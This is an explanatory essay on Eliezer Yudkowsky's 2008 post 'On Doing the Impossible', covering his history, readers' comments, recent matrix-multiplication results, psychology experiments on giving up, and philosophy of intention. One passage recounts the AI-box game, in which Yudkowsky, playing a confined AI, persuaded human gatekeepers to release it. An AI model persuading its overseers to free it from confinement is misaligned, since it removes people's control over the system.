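# Yudkowsky's "On Doing the Impossible": how to work on problems that look unsolvable

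## The 2008 post and the history behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *On Doing the Impossible* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 6 October 2008. The essay is about research problems that look unsolvable and the kind of persistence needed to work on them. Yudkowsky draws his advice from his own ten years in artificial intelligence, including plans he had since come to regard as mistakes, and the advice is hard to judge without that history.

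Yudkowsky was then 29, a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had helped start in 2000. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That year, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky (2008).

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about forming more accurate beliefs despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases. A few dozen people wrote for it, but according to its *About* page most posts came from Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a sister blog, Less Wrong, which now also hosts his older posts. On 19 October 2008, in the same month as the essay, the blogger nameandnature (2008), who had been reading through the archives, recommended Overcoming Bias to friends. The blogger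 praised Yudkowsky's writing as "clear and incisive" but was undecided about whether his ideas on AI were silly. The blogger also said that some of the posts about how wrong Yudkowsky used to be could get tedious; *On Doing the Impossible* is partly a post of that type.

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman AI that reliably acts for human good. He set out the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where "Friendly" means "benevolent" and the task is to find a design that would make an AI benevolent. A short introduction from the same spring, KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it as an AI whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". The capital F marks a technical term, so an AI with pleasant manners but harmful effects would not qualify.

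### From a Manhattan Project to a small institute

When Yudkowsky first decided to work on AI, he thought in terms of forty years, planetary computing networks, millions of programmers and possibly augmented humans. By 2008 he regarded this as a common mistake among people who speculate about AI. People who have no idea how to build an intelligent machine imagine devoting enormous resources to it, and the effort feels impressive enough to match the problem. He mentions a man on an AI mailing list who held that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and no less, and that anyone with that much money could have it at any time. Naming such a figure lets people feel that they know how to get AI when they still can't explain what intelligence is.

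He went ahead anyway because so many people were dying, about 55 million a year, or 150,000 a day. Yudkowsky wanted to hasten the Singularity, the point at which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter and soon leave human intelligence far behind. (*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in 1965.) He thought that bringing it forward by a single hour would be a reasonable use of a career. He presumably assumed, though he doesn't say so, that superhuman AI would prevent most of those deaths, in which case an hour would save some 6,000 lives. His calculation left out the danger that such an AI might itself kill people.

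In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote a long treatise on how to create a "seed AI", his term for an AI that improves itself. Brian Atkins had just sold a company called Hypermart and would later become the Singularity Institute's founding funder. He emailed Yudkowsky to ask whether a team of reasonable size could build a seed AI. Yudkowsky said no, because "it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years". For a while they considered a dot-com startup instead, to earn the money to build the AI.

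A year or two later Yudkowsky heard about open-source software, whose published code anyone can use and extend. He began to think that a small organisation could do some of the preliminary work, such as designing new computer languages, and that progress might continue if enough people found the early versions useful. The Singularity Institute started with this plan, which Yudkowsky later called "entirely wrong."

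Yudkowsky still tells the episode because a year of thinking had taken him from having nothing he could do to having something he could begin. This is awkward evidence for his advice, because a problem can look smaller when someone understands it better or when they misunderstand it in a new and more convenient way. By his own judgment, the open-source plan was a misunderstanding of this kind. He partly concedes this when he limits the claim to "what I thought I was trying to do".

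His entry into Friendly AI is a better case, and he calls it the more interesting one. At first he did not consider the problem at all, because he thought it "obviously impossible and useless to deceive a superintelligence" about the right course of action. This reasoning seems to presuppose that there is a right course, that a superintelligence would find it unaided, and that programmers who tried to influence the outcome could only add errors that the machine would see through. Once he dropped those assumptions, he faced a design problem. He describes this as moving from ignoring something "impossible" to taking on something "merely extremely difficult". He gives no date, but the Singularity Institute announced his book-length treatment in April 2001 and spoke of eight months' work, so he must have taken up the problem by the second half of 2000.

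### The change of mind in 2002

Yudkowsky's plans did not change at first when he took up Friendly AI. He describes this period in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which he posted on 30 September 2008, a week before *On Doing the Impossible*. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, carrying them out would have killed everyone. He would not tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have exaggerated his importance. He also didn't excuse himself for never having had any code to run, because he had fully intended to write it.

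Yudkowsky decided that for six years he had failed to update, meaning to change his plans when his beliefs changed. Even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, he had kept arguing for full speed. He had reasons for tolerating the risk of a basic mistake, and he accepted the familiar argument that if one project slows down for safety, a careless rival will finish first. In 2002 he came to think that such arguments, however good, had no bearing on whether the machine would work. Being the best project available would not save anyone either if it still fell short of what the problem required. He adopted the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

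This meant saying that he was not ready to write code and did not yet know how to build what he wanted. He says his status collapsed as a result. People in the field gave credit for a working program, or at least for being ready to start one as soon as the money came. They had no recognised place for someone who intended to build a general AI, could not yet do it, and was working on the missing piece. Some readers of the post responded in a similar way. One joked, "show us the code". Another compared him with a person who spends a lifetime thinking about how to write the Great American Novel and plans to write it afterwards.

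*On Doing the Impossible* doesn't discuss 2002, but that history helps explain its advice to "persevere". Yudkowsky had abandoned a plan but kept working on the problem, so taking the word to mean sticking to the current approach would contradict his own example.

Under the September post, a reader who signed as Cormac asked Yudkowsky how far his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. The question is also fair to ask about the October essay, where Yudkowsky reports that he now sees his problems more clearly than he used to.

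### Smaller problems, more work

Looking back, Yudkowsky concluded that he had overestimated the difficulty of "almost every single important problem", yet the total amount of work ahead of him had grown. He explains that when people declare a problem impossible, they drop it from their list of things to do. He had once written off both Friendly AI and a precise understanding of intelligence as impossible, so he had put no effort into either. When he stopped thinking of them as impossible, they added to his work. He calls the old logic "pretty deranged in retrospect", since a project's requirements don't depend on what the people working on it can do.

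Suppose, for example, that a researcher faces seven problems. Five look like ten years' work each, and the other two look hopeless, so the researcher leaves them out and estimates fifty years in total. After some study, the first five look like five years' work each, and the other two look like twenty. The estimate has risen to sixty-five years, even though every problem now looks easier.

Yudkowsky thinks he was lucky to learn this in the order he did. Had he understood at the start that the goal was a provably correct Friendly AI, and not merely a program able to improve itself, he "probably would have burst into flames". Instead he made two errors that happened to offset each other. He overestimated the difficulty of each problem he could see, and he had no idea how many he was missing. The first error led him to a forecast of forty years, which, unusually, only persuaded him to start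 sooner. Someone who gave up because of that forecast would not have found out that it was too high.

Yudkowsky noticed the change in himself when other people in AI were saying "Impossible!" about problems that seemed fairly straightforward to him but would have frightened him far more when he began. This led him to the distinction the essay's argument rests on, between what someone has proved impossible and what someone merely sees no way to do.

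All of this is one person's testimony about how hard his own work looked. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had neither a working general AI nor a finished theory of Friendly AI, so he could not check his old or new estimates against a solution. The history does at least show that his judgments of "impossible" changed a lot in a few years of study, which is reason enough to distrust the ones he made when he first met a problem.

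### Seconds, hours and years

The essay opens and closes with the word "persevere", which successful people in many fields offer as advice. Yudkowsky had taken it to mean working fourteen hours a day, which he could not do, and for years he believed he lacked perseverance altogether. When the work got too hard, he stopped and went to read or watch something, and he admits that this still hurt his pride. In 1998 he had defended himself by reasoning that only output matters, or that laziness is a virtue because it makes people back away from methods that fail.

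He later decided that the word covers three abilities, each for a different length of time. Over seconds, it means not giving up at the first sign of difficulty. Over hours, it means working. Over years, it means staying with a very hard problem even though it is inconvenient and other work would pay better. He had to learn not to give up in the first seconds, which he used to manage only some of the time. Working for hours was still "a constant struggle" for him in 2008, while staying with a problem for years came naturally.

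He had noticed only the daily struggle, because it was painful. He noticed the other two parts when he met people who lacked them. Some immediately called anything they didn't want to attempt impossible. Others would take on a project that promised success in "five years" but avoided one that might need a couple of decades. He thought most researchers working on general AI were there because each believed he had found the key to finishing the job quickly.

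A commenter called rw objected to the part about spending years on a problem. Someone who keeps at such a problem presumably finds the work rewarding, rw argued, so it is wrong to describe them as giving up higher rewards elsewhere. Yudkowsky's own report tends to support this, since the long commitment he praises is the part he found easiest. For readers with the opposite temperament, who can put in long days but get restless after a year, the essay identifies the difficulty but offers little method for overcoming it.

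Yudkowsky also writes that most people should stick to the possible. He calls talent "only the ante to sit down at the table", where the chips are the years of one's life. A professional poker player wrote in to say that the right word was "buy-in", the whole sum a player puts at risk. Yudkowsky kept "ante", but at some point he changed another word in the sentence. Readers in 2008 quoted it as "natural talent", and the LessWrong text now reads "exceptional talent".

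### Companion posts and first readers

Yudkowsky posted the essay as one of five on effort within eight days. *Trying to Try*, on 1 October, warns against aiming for a respectable attempt instead of the result. *Use the Try Harder, Luke*, on 2 October, invents a quarrel between George Lucas and Mark Hamill over the *Star Wars* scene in which Luke Skywalker gives up on lifting his spaceship. *On Doing the Impossible* followed on 6 October. *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, on 7 October, is about trying in ways that one's training does not provide. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, on 8 October, adds the mental stance that *On Doing the Impossible* had left out.

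The five posts later became the end of a longer collection, "Challenging the Difficult". Its LessWrong Wiki page describes it as a sequence on how to do things that are difficult or "impossible", and lists the five in their original order after ten other posts on ambition, humility and self-improvement. The book edition of *On Doing the Impossible* differs from the LessWrong text only in small ways. It changes "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion" and "pre-Singularity career" to "pre-explosion career", and it uses the Singularity Institute's newer name, even in the passage about the institute's founding.

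In the first comment, Thom Blake guessed that history would remember Yudkowsky "for the journey more than its end", as it remembers Lao Zi or Sun Zi, and asked him to keep writing even if Friendly AI came to nothing. Another reader, Nominull, replied that if any history was left to remember him, it would be because the first superhuman intelligence had not destroyed the world. Yudkowsky told Blake he would say thanks, except that being remembered this way was "so completely not what I am trying to do".

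Julian Morrison reported a quiet "aha" and a change of direction. Yudkowsky, who said he was never sure whether his writing would work, asked which passage had prompted it. Morrison explained that he had always given up on even medium-hard problems, concluding that he couldn't do them. He now saw that pushing into a problem can turn a sheer cliff into a hill climb, and that the danger of giving up returns each time the next stretch looks like a cliff. This is an accurate summary of the essay, but it records only what Morrison resolved to do that day, not what came of it. About two years later another admirer, diegocaleiro, listed the passages that had helped him, then remarked that such reasoning would persuade only someone who already thought well of its author.

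## Why a problem can look impossible and still be solvable

According to Yudkowsky, people use the word "impossible" in two ways. Sometimes they have a mathematical proof that nobody can do the thing given certain axioms, which makes it provably impossible. Otherwise they mean "I can't see any way to do that", and the thing is only seemingly impossible. Yudkowsky says he had only ever used the word in the second sense.

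A problem can look impossible to someone who doesn't understand the field, because they search their mind for a way to solve it and find none. Yudkowsky takes this as a fact about the person, not the problem: "Confusion exists in the map, not in the territory." Someone who sees no way to a solution also can't tell how much work will be left once they understand the field. A year or two of study may clear up the confusion, and the problem may then look much easier. He thinks this is especially likely with the most confusing problems, which are also the most intimidating. But people who believe a problem is impossible don't study it, so they never find out whether they were wrong, which Yudkowsky calls a vicious cycle.

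Yudkowsky adds that the person needs enough ability to make progress and has to avoid blind alleys or back out of them. Both conditions are reasonable, but nobody can check in advance whether they are met, and afterwards people can use them to excuse any failure. If a researcher finds a problem as baffling after five years as on the first day, the argument gives no way to tell whether they lacked ability, followed a wrong lead, or were working on a problem with no solution.

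Yudkowsky also names two tasks that are bad practice for "doing the impossible". One is building a star from scratch, which physicists know would be enormously hard because they know roughly how a star burns. The other is building a perpetual motion machine out of gears, which known physics rules out. People understand both subjects well, and more study would not make either task look easier.

An anonymous commenter said that anyone who has taken three college courses has noticed the effect Yudkowsky describes, because related problems get easier with practice. This is true, but courses set problems that somebody has already solved, so a student's experience is a weaker guide to unsolved ones.

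### Matrix multiplication

A recent result in mathematics illustrates both senses of "impossible". A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. For two n-by-n grids, the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger grid reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries.

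By 2024, researchers had lowered the best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to about 2.371, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Then they were nearly stuck. Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) lists two of the latest records, 2.371339 and 2.371177. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had already reported that researchers were reaching the limits of the method they had relied on for decades.

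In late September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is below 2.258, and on 2 October it released another that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The recent records had all come from refining an identity that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990, while OpenAI's proof started from identities for multiplying polynomials. The proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Pass then gave an explicit algorithm, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is far too large for practical use.

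On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A computer has checked the exponent in the proof language Lean. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each takes a trillion multiplications by the schoolbook method, and the answer has 100 million entries. The theorem shows that every method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions for matrices of this size, not counting additions.

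Maier also describes a narrower result by Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, who showed that 9/4 is the best value that the type of argument OpenAI used in October can give. That was also a proof of impossibility, but only for one method, and it left open whether a different method could go lower. A proof that a goal is impossible is easy to confuse with a proof that one method can't reach it, so it helps to ask which is meant when someone says "it has been proved you can't get below this."

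At the start of 2026, nobody knew how to reach an exponent of 2.3 or 2.2. Both seemed impossible, and no one could tell that only one of them was. By the end of November, an AI had passed 2.3, and 2.2 had been proved impossible. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that failing to see a way is weak evidence that none exists. It also shows the risk in his advice. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and a talented, patient person could have spent thirty years trying to reach it without any sign that it was impossible.

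The case fits the vicious cycle less well, because experts kept working on the problem even when it looked hopeless. Over decades they barely improved the exponent, until an AI took a different approach.

### What the odds require

Yudkowsky's evidence is that problems in AI came to feel less intimidating as he studied them. He does not say how many problems stayed intimidating, for him or for anyone else, so a reader can't tell how often the advice works.

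Whether a seemingly impossible problem is worth attempting depends partly on how often such attempts succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 researchers each spend five years on a different problem of this kind and 10 succeed, but nobody can tell beforehand which 10. Each researcher then has a one-in-ten chance, so an attempt is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 years of the ordinary work the researcher would otherwise have done. If only one in 100 succeeded, a solution would have to be worth more than 500 years of that work.

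Suppose all 10 who succeeded felt their problem getting easier along the way, and so did 45 of the 90 who failed. Then 55 people could truthfully report what Yudkowsky reports, but only 10 of them, or 18%, would have a solution. The feeling would be a good sign, since it raises the chance of success from 10% to 18%, but most people who had it would still fail.

Real counts of this type are rare, but mathematics now has one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems, and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much,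 the total was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

A one-in-ten chance of success is a poor reason to spend five years of your life on a problem, but it can be an excellent reason to spend a few hours of computing on it. A mathematician today might reasonably let a model try a problem before committing years to it. These problems all had exact statements, but people don't yet agree on what a solution would look like for Yudkowsky's favourite examples, such as explaining consciousness in terms of simpler parts.

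Yudkowsky gives no odds of success, but he says bluntly that few people should attempt impossible problems. He calls "never give up" ridiculous, considers learning when to lose hope an important skill, and would reserve impossible problems for "very special occasions". A person may have cause to attempt one if they can imagine something worse than wasting their life, or want something more than the thirty or so years they would risk on it. He also warns that persevering through difficulties keeps life difficult, and that there are easier ways to get glamour and respect. This advice tells readers how much they should care before they start, but it doesn't help them judge whether their particular problem can be solved.

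### Working on solvable problems first

In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Phil Goetz objected that philosophers began working on "impossible" problems thousands of years ago, and science began when some of them gave up and turned to problems they had some chance of solving. He wrote that this approach eventually solved most of the "impossible" problems too. If he is right, working on such a problem directly is usually slower. Another commenter gave the example of Christiaan Huygens, who noticed that the pendulums of his clocks always ended up swinging in opposite directions. The principle behind this small puzzle turned out to apply to lasers and fireflies as well.

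Goetz's comment is three sentences long and gives no examples. Michael Vassar, another commenter, asked for the book-length version that Goetz had once suggested writing. One could reply to Goetz that somebody has to keep thinking about the large problem, or nobody will know which of the many solvable problems bear on it. One could also reply that the indirect route took centuries. That was acceptable for the philosophers' questions, which had no deadline, but Yudkowsky was worried about a problem he thought people had to solve before someone built a superhuman AI.

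Yudkowsky's post cites Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who used to ask other scientists which problems in their field were important, and then why they were working on something else. Yudkowsky answers that important problems often look frightening and promise no publications. But in his 1986 talk "You and Your Research", Hamming said that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable attack on it. He did not count time travel, teleportation and antigravity as important, despite their huge potential consequences, because nobody had an attack. This definition fits poorly with Yudkowsky's argument, because it excludes any problem that no one yet sees how to approach, however much depends on it.

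Yudkowsky could reply that a person may need a year of study to find a way to attack a problem. Hamming's talk describes a less time-consuming approach. Great scientists, he said, keep ten or twenty important problems in mind while they do other work, and drop everything when a new idea bears on one of them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, recommended another middle course in the title of a 2011 post, *Hack Away at the Edges*. Both approaches suit a person who can't risk losing five years, but they don't guarantee that anyone will work on the confusing centre of a problem, where Yudkowsky thinks study helps most.

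### Experiments on giving up

Psychologists have tested parts of the vicious cycle with small puzzles. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) used water-jar problems, which involve measuring out an amount of water by pouring it between jars. They told people truthfully how likely a problem was to be solvable, then gave them unsolvable ones. Across three experiments, people kept trying longer when the stated chance was higher. They also tried longer when the puzzle had more possible states to explore. Payne and Duggan consider this rational, since people were weighing their chance of success against the effort of finding a solution. Believing that a problem is unsolvable therefore reduces effort, but this does harm only if the belief is wrong.

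First impressions of whether a problem can be solved are often wrong. In *Initial judgment of solvability in non-verbal problems* (2019), Lauterman and Ackerman used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which eight figures follow a rule and the solver must find the ninth. They made half of the puzzles unsolvable by swapping figures around. Participants looked at each of 30 puzzles for up to four seconds and guessed whether it had a solution, then later tried to solve them. They tended to call the difficult puzzles unsolvable and the easy ones solvable, whether or not a solution existed. They also spent more time on the puzzles they had guessed were solvable. This is the vicious cycle on a small scale, because people worked less on puzzles when they mistook difficulty for impossibility.

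Later work only partly supports this finding. In the follow-up experiments of *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), researchers told participants that 33%, 50% or 66% of the problems were solvable, although the true figure was always 50%. These figures influenced their first guesses. With Raven's matrices, the guesses again predicted how people approached the later attempt, but with word puzzles (such as finding a word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce"; the answer is "apple") they did not. *Training improves discrimination of judgements of solvability* found that practice made people better at telling solvable anagrams from unsolvable ones, but their judgments predicted later success no better than before.

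A first impression of difficulty also contains some information. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, problems that looked harder at the start took people longer to solve. Yudkowsky's advice to distrust the first impression is sound, but ignoring that impression altogether would be a mistake.

The strongest evidence against the vicious cycle is that people in these laboratory experiments don't seem to quit too soon. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, reviews earlier experiments in which participants could answer "I don't know". On word puzzles they did so about 25% of the time, although only 55% of the answers they submitted were right. On a set of misleading maths and logic questions, they opted out just 7% of the time and got only about 35% of their submitted answers right. Ackerman concludes that people, if anything, opt out too rarely.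 In one of the word-puzzle experiments, people who used both options took 44 seconds on average before opting out and 26 seconds before submitting an answer, so they weren't opting out at the first sign of difficulty. In the five experiments of *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, few students quit even when the problems had no solution.

Some evidence from open-ended tasks points the other way. *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* describes work by Lucas and Nordgren in which people thinking up ideas often expected their creativity to decline over the session, though it tended to hold steady or increase. Perhaps people stay too long with a well-defined puzzle and expect too little from more time on a task with no fixed answer. Research on a confusing problem is more like the open-ended task.

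All these tasks took seconds or minutes, whereas Yudkowsky is describing someone who dismisses a whole field without ever working on it. These experiments can't measure how often that happens, because the experimenters gave every participant the problem to work on.

### Stating exactly why

In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky adds that someone who can say precisely what makes a problem impossible is often close to solving it. He doesn't explain why in that essay, but a likely reason is that stating the obstacle precisely turns a vague feeling of impossibility, which gives a person nothing to work on, into an argument with premises, one of which may be false.

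A reader called bfinn suggested public-key encryption as an example of something that once seemed clearly impossible. It lets you send a secret message even if everyone can see the coded text and knows how you coded it. It relies on procedures that are easy to carry out but extremely hard to reverse without a secret key. The obvious objection, that an eavesdropper could run the procedure backwards, assumes that undoing the procedure is about as easy as doing it.

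Multiplying two n × n matrices is another example. The answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so n³ seems to be the minimum. This assumes that each entry needs its own separate work, but Strassen's method saves multiplications by sharing work among the entries. With the perpetual motion machine, every premise holds up, so the exact statement becomes a proof that the machine can't work. Either outcome is useful, because the person learns whether the problem is impossible or only looked that way.

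These examples benefit from hindsight, since we now know which premise was false. Yudkowsky says "often" without counting cases. Stating exactly why a problem looks impossible can also take most of the effort. For example, OpenAI's paper on why no method can beat an exponent of 9/4 is 111 pages long.

Raemon (2025), in *What are your impossible problems?*, set out to turn the rule into an exercise called "What (exactly) is impossible about this?". A person lists precisely why their goal is impossible and may notice that it is only very hard, or not even that. Raemon had trouble finding examples that felt real but took only about three steps to diagnose. One suggestion was coping with depression, which distorts the thinking that the exercise depends on. Another, about due process, had something like eight impossible parts. The problem that prompted the exercise was how to "deal with AI takeoff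 before AI takes off", which Raemon wanted to save for the end.

The post was a request for examples, so it doesn't show whether the exercise works, but a reader called mishka came close to doing it in a reply. Mishka offered the goal of losing weight slowly, from a body mass index of 30 to 25, without serious drugs. The obstacle, mishka explained, is that it is easy to gain half a point very quickly, and after a few days the new level tends to stick. So the task is to reverse each small gain within days, which is difficult but gives a person something to try. Jay Bailey offered several goals, including working 60-hour weeks reliably and becoming a professional tennis player at 33. Raemon asked Bailey to pick the ones that mattered most, imagine starting on them, and say where the "impossible" part came in.

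## Intending to succeed without expecting to

After listing exactly why a problem looks impossible, a person still has to work on it with that list in mind. Yudkowsky thinks people often go wrong here by aiming to make a good effort, which is then all they produce.

### Trying to try

In *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky asks what people mean by "I'm going to flip that switch." No plan is certain to work, so the speaker means that they will look for a plan that should flip the switch and carry it out. Someone who says "I'm going to *try* to flip that switch" may mean the same thing while allowing for failure. But they may have slipped into the different goal of having a plan that might flip the switch, which they can achieve even if they never flip it.

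Yudkowsky considers aiming to "maximize the probability of success" a much lower bar than aiming to succeed, even though it sounds more rigorous. Anyone can check whether a goal was achieved, but the person making the effort usually decides whether they did all they could, and almost any effort will satisfy them. He imagines someone who wants to try to make a million dollars and buys a lottery ticket with the dollar left over from lunch. This person has used all their available resources, but only because they decided what counted as available. If they doubt that the plan was the best one, they can compare it with a worse one.

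On paper, maximising your chance of success and trying to succeed are the same goal, because both lead to the same plan. Yudkowsky's point is about self-deception, a habit most readers will recognise, though he offers no data for it. His remedy is to ask what needs to be done instead of what you can do. The answer might be three times your life savings, "and you must produce it or fail". Asking this is a good way to notice a feeble effort, but it can also lead people to risk more than they can safely lose.

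### Four levels of effort

*Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* ranks four levels of effort. The lowest is *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger", which means always working to do better than last time. This may be too slow, since someone who improves every day may still need years to become strong enough. Some problems also allow only one attempt.

The next level up is *isshokenmei*, a desperate effort made as if your life were at stake. *Make an Extraordinary Effort* traces the word to the loyalty a samurai offered in return for his position. Most people can make a desperate effort for thirty seconds to lift a heavy weight, but that won't help if the weight is a truck. Desperation makes people try the methods they already know harder, which is little use when none of them seems likely to work.

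An extraordinary effort means trying something outside your training and your comfort zone. Yudkowsky thinks it is better but more dangerous than a desperate effort, because a bad creative idea may blow up the truck and several bystanders, while straining at the truck may tear a muscle. He once told a friend of his brother's to break rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason. An extraordinary effort can also fall short in the same way as trying to try, since someone can brainstorm for five minutes, reject all their wild ideas and truthfully report that they left their comfort zone.

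At the highest level, which Yudkowsky calls "shut up and do the impossible", only the result counts. He adds no new technique at this level. The person may brainstorm as before, but they don't consider the job finished when they run out of ideas. Yudkowsky warns several times that they can still fail.

### The tension and the ways out of it

A person taking this stance has to keep in mind every reason they could fail, including their expectation that every technique they know will fail. At the same time, they have to intend to solve the problem and count nothing less as success. Yudkowsky says this creates an "awful tension", because they don't know whether they will succeed.

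Yudkowsky rejects several ways people escape the tension between intending to succeed and not expecting to. They can give up. They can accept a bad solution because having one is a relief, which is easier if they have forgotten why the problem looked impossible. They can have faith that they will succeed, perhaps because they believe the universe rewards effort, but Yudkowsky doesn't allow anyone to raise their confidence even slightly above their honest estimate. Finally, they can take comfort in having tried, since someone who wants only a chance of success is sure to get it.

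Yudkowsky illustrates the stance with a game in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person to release it. Many people thought this was impossible, since the other player could keep saying no. Yudkowsky won the first three games and lost the last two.

The players kept their conversations secret. A commenter objected that secret records can't serve as evidence, because readers couldn't rule out that Yudkowsky and his opponents had agreed on the result. One of those opponents wrote in the same thread that both players had followed "the spirit as well as the letter" of the rules. This testimony is some evidence, but outsiders still can't check what happened. The game is a weak test of the stance in any case, because Yudkowsky admits that winning never seemed impossible to him.

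### Intention without expectation

An example from the philosopher Donald Davidson suggests that a person can intend to do something without expecting to succeed. A man presses hard on a sheet of paper to make ten carbon copies at once, without any confidence that the bottom copies will be legible. Davidson argued that if all ten come out, the man has made them intentionally. If the tenth copy is blank, he will probably think he has failed and start again, which makes little sense if he intended only to press hard and hoped for the rest.

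Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of larger plans, distinguishes doubting that you will do something from believing that you won't. He thinks it is irrational to intend what you believe you won't do, because you can't build a consistent plan around it. Doubt is compatible with intention, so a cyclist can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may absent-mindedly ride past it. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction when he says that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. Someone can expect every technique they know to fail without believing that they will fail, because they may find a new one.

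A person can even intend something that has become impossible, as long as they haven't noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn.

Marušić and Schwenkler tie intention much more closely to belief. In *Intending is Believing*, they argue that to intend to do something is simply to believe that you will do it, where the belief comes from reasoning about what to do. If they are right, nobody can adopt Yudkowsky's stance, because anyone who intends to solve a problem believes they will.

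Berislav Marušić shares Yudkowsky's suspicion of the word "try". In *Evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he finds something wrong with weakening a promise to do something into a promise merely to try, even though it is hard to see what more anyone can do. But unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks someone who seriously decides to do a difficult thing should believe they will do it, even if the evidence suggests they may well not.

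Marušić limits this advice to things that are "up to us", meaning things we won't fail at as long as we keep trying, such as quitting smoking or running a marathon. An unsolved research problem is different, because a person can work on it until they die and still fail. His advice therefore doesn't require a researcher to expect success. But the broader theory that intending is believing still seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's advice. Under that theory, a doubtful researcher could apparently intend only to keep working, while Yudkowsky wants them to intend to solve the problem.

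Rioux, in *Hope*, argues that even a marathon runner doesn't need to believe she will succeed. She describes Betsy, who has often failed to get fit and rates her chances as low, but has decided to run a marathon, not merely to try. Betsy experiments with training plans, finds a running partner and hires an expensive coach. She believes neither that she will succeed nor that she will fail. It would be strange to call her insincere, and Rioux concludes that hope is enough for a serious decision. By hope she means wanting an outcome, believing it is possible but not certain, and keeping one's attention on that possibility. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, also hold that a person can sincerely commit to a goal while believing only that success is possible.

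These examples are good evidence that the stance is coherent, but it gets harder to hold as the odds worsen. Someone who puts their chance of success at one in a thousand would ordinarily say they expect to fail, and both Bratman and Yudkowsky see a problem with intending to succeed while expecting failure.

### Refusing to give a probability

Yudkowsky suggests that someone working on a problem that looks impossible "might even be justified in refusing to use probabilities". When people asked how likely he was to build a Friendly AI, he said he didn't know how to answer. He had solved some problems that looked impossible, but this one was harder, and he planned to work on it for longer. His chance of success depended so heavily on his own choices and on things he didn't know that any estimate would be "wildly unstable". Refusing to give an estimate also conveniently lets a person avoid admitting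 that they expect to fail.

One commenter replied that the outside view (estimating the chance of success from how similar attempts have gone) is most suitable in such uncertain cases. Another, under *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, pointed Yudkowsky to Robin Hanson's post *You Are Never Entitled to Your Opinion*.

The difficulty with the outside view is deciding which attempts are similar. In 2008 Yudkowsky could have compared himself with people who had already solved one or two problems that looked impossible, or with people who had set out to build a general AI, none of whom had succeeded. These comparisons lead to very different answers, so it is fair to call the estimate unstable.

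But an unstable estimate is still useful. A donor, or a student deciding whether to join the project, would learn more from "somewhere between nothing and 5%" than from a refusal to estimate. Anyone who spends thirty years on a problem is also betting that the chance is high enough, whether or not they put a number on it. Yudkowsky himself later gave very low estimates of humanity's chances.

A person could use the outside view to estimate the odds before committing to a problem, and then stop recalculating them every week. That would protect them from daily discouragement without hiding the odds from themselves or others. They would still need a way to tell when the odds had changed enough to matter.

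### When to stop

Yudkowsky considers knowing when to lose hope a skill, but *On Doing the Impossible* gives no rule for it. His earlier essay *Just Lose Hope Already* (2007) describes a young property investor who owed banks more than two million dollars on eight houses and still wouldn't accept defeat. That easy case offers little help to a researcher who has made some progress and can't tell whether it is enough.

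In *Use the Try Harder, Luke*, the fictional Mark Hamill begs for Luke to spend at least five minutes trying to lift the spaceship before he gives up. Five minutes is a sensible minimum, but no one can use it to judge when they have done enough. One commenter thought Luke was right to stop. If he had waded in and tried to lift the ship with his back, the commenter wrote, he might have shifted it a little, but he would soon have had good reason to fear an injury, even with the galaxy's best weightlifting coach telling him it could be done.

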